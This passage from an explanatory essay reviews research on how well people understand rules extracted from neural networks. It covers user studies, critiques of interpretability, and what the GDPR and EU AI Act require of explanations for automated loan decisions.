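The same knowledge can be easier to use in one format than in another. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using decision tables, decision trees or rules. According to Muggleton and colleagues' summary, people were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables, and preferred them. The loan network's eight-row table is easy to use because the reader only has to find the right row. But full tables soon become too long, so this advantage is limited to small problems.

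Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what makes rules slow to read. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed practice questions. Participants used hand-written rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit an imaginary alien. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each newly defined term, which stood for a combination of conditions, added about six seconds. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy. (The paper's text and its table of results disagree about whether the effect of extra rules was statistically significant for foods or for medicines.)

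People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions than when they referred to it by a new name, so naming a network's intermediate results may not always make its rules easier to read. DeepRED needed 128 rules to describe the XOR network with eight inputs, while fourteen would be enough with six named intermediate results. At the rates that Lage and colleagues measured, the 114 extra rules would take a reader nearly two minutes, and the six new terms a little over half a minute. The version with names should still be quicker, although the experiments tested no more than ten rules and five new terms.

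Good design can reduce the time people need to read rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports that people were much faster at reading rules, and no less accurate, when the layout lined up conditions on the same feature. Replacing symbols with small graphics also helped, but less.

### Rules and weights for the same network

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) provide the most direct evidence about extracted rules. They trained one small neural network to rate wines and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, then approximated each with a decision tree and with a weighted sum. Both approximations agreed with the network on 90 percent of the cases in the experiment. The 340 participants studied the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's answers, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others, and then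 tried to reverse an answer by changing one feature.

| Task | Success with rules | Success with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for a mushroom, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer for a wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the answer for a wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules helped people predict both networks' answers while they could see the tree. When they had to remember it, success fell to 63.9 percent on both datasets, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Rules may therefore work better in a refusal letter, which an applicant can reread, than in training for staff who have to work from memory.

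The last row is a bigger problem for advocates of rules, because a rule seems to tell Dana, the refused loan applicant, directly what would change the outcome. The wine tree's thresholds were evidently not where the network's answers changed, and people who relied on them tended to make small changes that often failed to reverse the answer. For mushrooms, rules and weights did equally well. The wine result is as much a failure of extraction as of reading, and it resembles the low scores White and d'Avila Garcez found when they tested whether explanations could locate such boundaries.

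Higher fidelity does not always help people understand a model, however. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions using explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent correct, and some differences in correctness did not affect their understanding. The explanations resembled feature scores, so the finding may not apply to rules, where one wrong threshold can mislead everyone who uses the rule.

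### Translating logic into English

If rules are hard to read, a language model could translate them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. A logic-learning program had learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults, and language models explained this strategy in English.

The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. All three groups then solved problems about circuits, water pipes and ordered lists, and did not differ significantly on any of the three. Among the 56 people who had started well, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

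Three language-model judges had rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies, but two of the three had also written some of the explanations. Ai and colleagues suspect that the explanations were too wordy for the task and that the judges didn't mark them down for it. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may explain better. Even so, ratings from a language model are a poor substitute for testing people.

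The study also supports keeping a formal version. Some highly rated explanations made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The experts could reject them by comparing them with the learned program, which a reader with only the fluent English could not have done.

### Checking the answer

Understanding an explanation may not lead to a better decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person advised by an AI system only if it lets them verify that the advice is correct. If a program reports that a maze has an exit and draws the route, anyone can check the answer by tracing the route. But Fok and Weld think that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

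Their argument fits a pattern in earlier experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that explanations had improved the decisions people made with an AI only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In those cases, people would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In Bansal, Wu and colleagues' own experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

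Rules have the same problem. Suppose a loan officer sees the rule that the network refuses applicants with high debt and a missed payment. The officer can confirm that an applicant meets both conditions, and a solver can prove that the network always follows the rule, but neither check shows whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

Some errors are still easy to catch. If Dana never missed a payment, the rule shows that the bank's records are wrong. A radiologist who sees a rule connecting the word "portable" to pneumonia can reject it without knowing whether the patient is ill. Symbolic explanations are even more useful when rules define the right answer. If the law sets the conditions for a benefit, a claimant can compare each step of the explanation with the law.

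Fok and Weld's argument also applies only to people who take advice. An auditor wants to know what the network does, not whether Dana will repay. For that purpose, a rule that someone can check against the network is valuable even if it improves no individual decision.

### The case for doing without explanations

Some critics reject the demand for explanations altogether. Hinton, whose soft decision tree was an attempt at explanation, told *Wired* in 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations. Hinton argued that people cannot explain most of what they do, and that someone who has to justify a hiring decision must make up a story. Hinton said regulators should instead run experiments to find out whether a system is biased or more dangerous than a person. In 2020 Hinton asked whether an unexplainable AI surgeon with a 90 percent cure rate should be illegal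 when a human surgeon cures 80 percent.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

But institutions ask judges and loan officers for reasons so that other people can challenge those reasons and hold later decisions to them, not to learn how their brains work. It can also be harder to judge a network by its performance than the surgeon example suggests. The cure rate is a reliable guide only if the patients it was measured on resemble the ones the surgeon will treat. The pneumonia model could do well at hospitals where the word "portable" was correlated with illness and then fail elsewhere.

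Hinton's experiments could reveal such faults if someone knew what to test. For example, a bank can change only the postcode on thousands of applications and see whether the decisions change, which is probably easier than extracting rules. Extraction is more useful for finding faults that nobody suspected, so it complements performance testing. The AI surgeon should probably be allowed to operate while researchers look for such faults.

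In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. Krishnan adds that treating interpretability as the problem hides other ways of reaching those goals.

The charge of vagueness is less damaging to symbolic extraction than to explainable AI in general. Fidelity, soundness and abductive explanations have exact definitions, although none of them defines human understanding. Krishnan's point about goals is harder to answer. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, for example, did not need extracted rules to measure unfairness. For each goal, advocates need to show that symbolic knowledge works better than the alternatives. They have a good case when the goal is to prove something about every possible input,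 because a proof needs a formal statement.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues write in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real work, and that people often generate them and then discard them without acting on them. Rudin, a co-author, wants readable models instead of explained black boxes, so this complaint does not come only from people who are content with opaque systems.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that years of trying have produced little of practical use. They prefer to work from the top down, by studying and controlling patterns of activity across many neurons.

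This objection applies to DeepRED and to attempts to recover whole programs from large models, but not to TREPAN, which ignores the neurons and describes only the network's behaviour. A high-level description can also be symbolic. Meteorologists, for example, write the laws of air flow as equations without following individual air molecules. Critics could correctly reply that nobody has yet found comparable laws for language models.

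Neel Nanda moved in a similar direction but continued to study the inside of networks. In March 2025, his team at Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after simple linear probes did better than them at detecting harmful requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to using partial methods that solve specific safety problems. The team planned to judge methods by measurable results and try simple ones first.

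Advocates of symbolic knowledge can use some of these methods, as Wagner and d'Avila Garcez did when they defined predicates such as "striped" with linear probes. But a team that can already detect harmful requests with a probe does not need a rule base that explains the rest of the model. Nanda's approach supports extracting a few rules for a particular purpose, which is far less than d'Avila Garcez and Lamb hoped for.

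### What the law requires

Advocates sometimes argue that people need symbolic explanations because of the law. Stan and colleagues call symbolic methods "uniquely well-suited" to the transparency that the EU's AI Act and similar rules require.

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. "Logic" here has its everyday sense of how the decision was reached, and the text does not mention formal rules. A recital also refers to an explanation of the decision, but recitals help courts interpret the law and create no separate duty.

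The EU's highest court clarified this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be.

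The ruling supports part of the case for symbolic explanation, because the words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to the system, not just plausible. But a complete list of ten thousand extracted rules would probably not be concise enough, however faithful it was. For Dana, one sentence of ordinary English would be enough: "We would have approved the loan if you had not had high debt."

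Even short explanations of this kind can confuse people. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people understood feature-based explanations better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the outcome. Twelve participants also complained that explanations lacked "reasoning" for the rules. MYCIN had a similar limitation, since it could display a rule but not justify it.

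Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This article does not require symbolic explanations either. A rule or a short list of decisive features might satisfy it.

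An amendment has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, the GDPR is the more important law for someone in Dana's position.

Longo and colleagues explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US banks to give reasons when they refuse credit. This law too requires reasons but does not require them to be expressed in logic. Stan and colleagues make a better argument about record-keeping. If a bank logs which rule applied to each applicant and which version of the model was in use, an auditor has specific records to check. The law does not require that format, but it could make compliance easier to prove.

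### Correct knowledge that nobody understands

Extraction could also succeed completely and still leave people without understanding. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, and calls this the "dystopia of future science".

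How much it matters that people can understand a symbolic explanation depends on its purpose. An engineer can rely on a verified program without reading its proof, because a small checker has confirmed the proof. A bank could likewise rely on a proof that its network ignores postcodes, even if the proof is long. Physicists also want to understand why an answer is correct, and translating a network into equations would not achieve that if the equations made no sense to them.

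Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is trying to teach people what neural networks have learned. According to Newsroom America, Kim had chess grandmasters solve puzzles to learn ideas from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, without any verbal explanation. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped at least some of the ideas. By Michie's standard, this kind of teaching can succeed without the machine producing any written rules.

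Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, though, and a physicist who had absorbed an idea this way might be unable to explain it to colleagues. Krenn hopes that new tools, possibly AI systems themselves, will break difficult solutions into manageable pieces. That would help if the pieces fit together simply, but otherwise a physicist might understand every piece and still not follow the whole.
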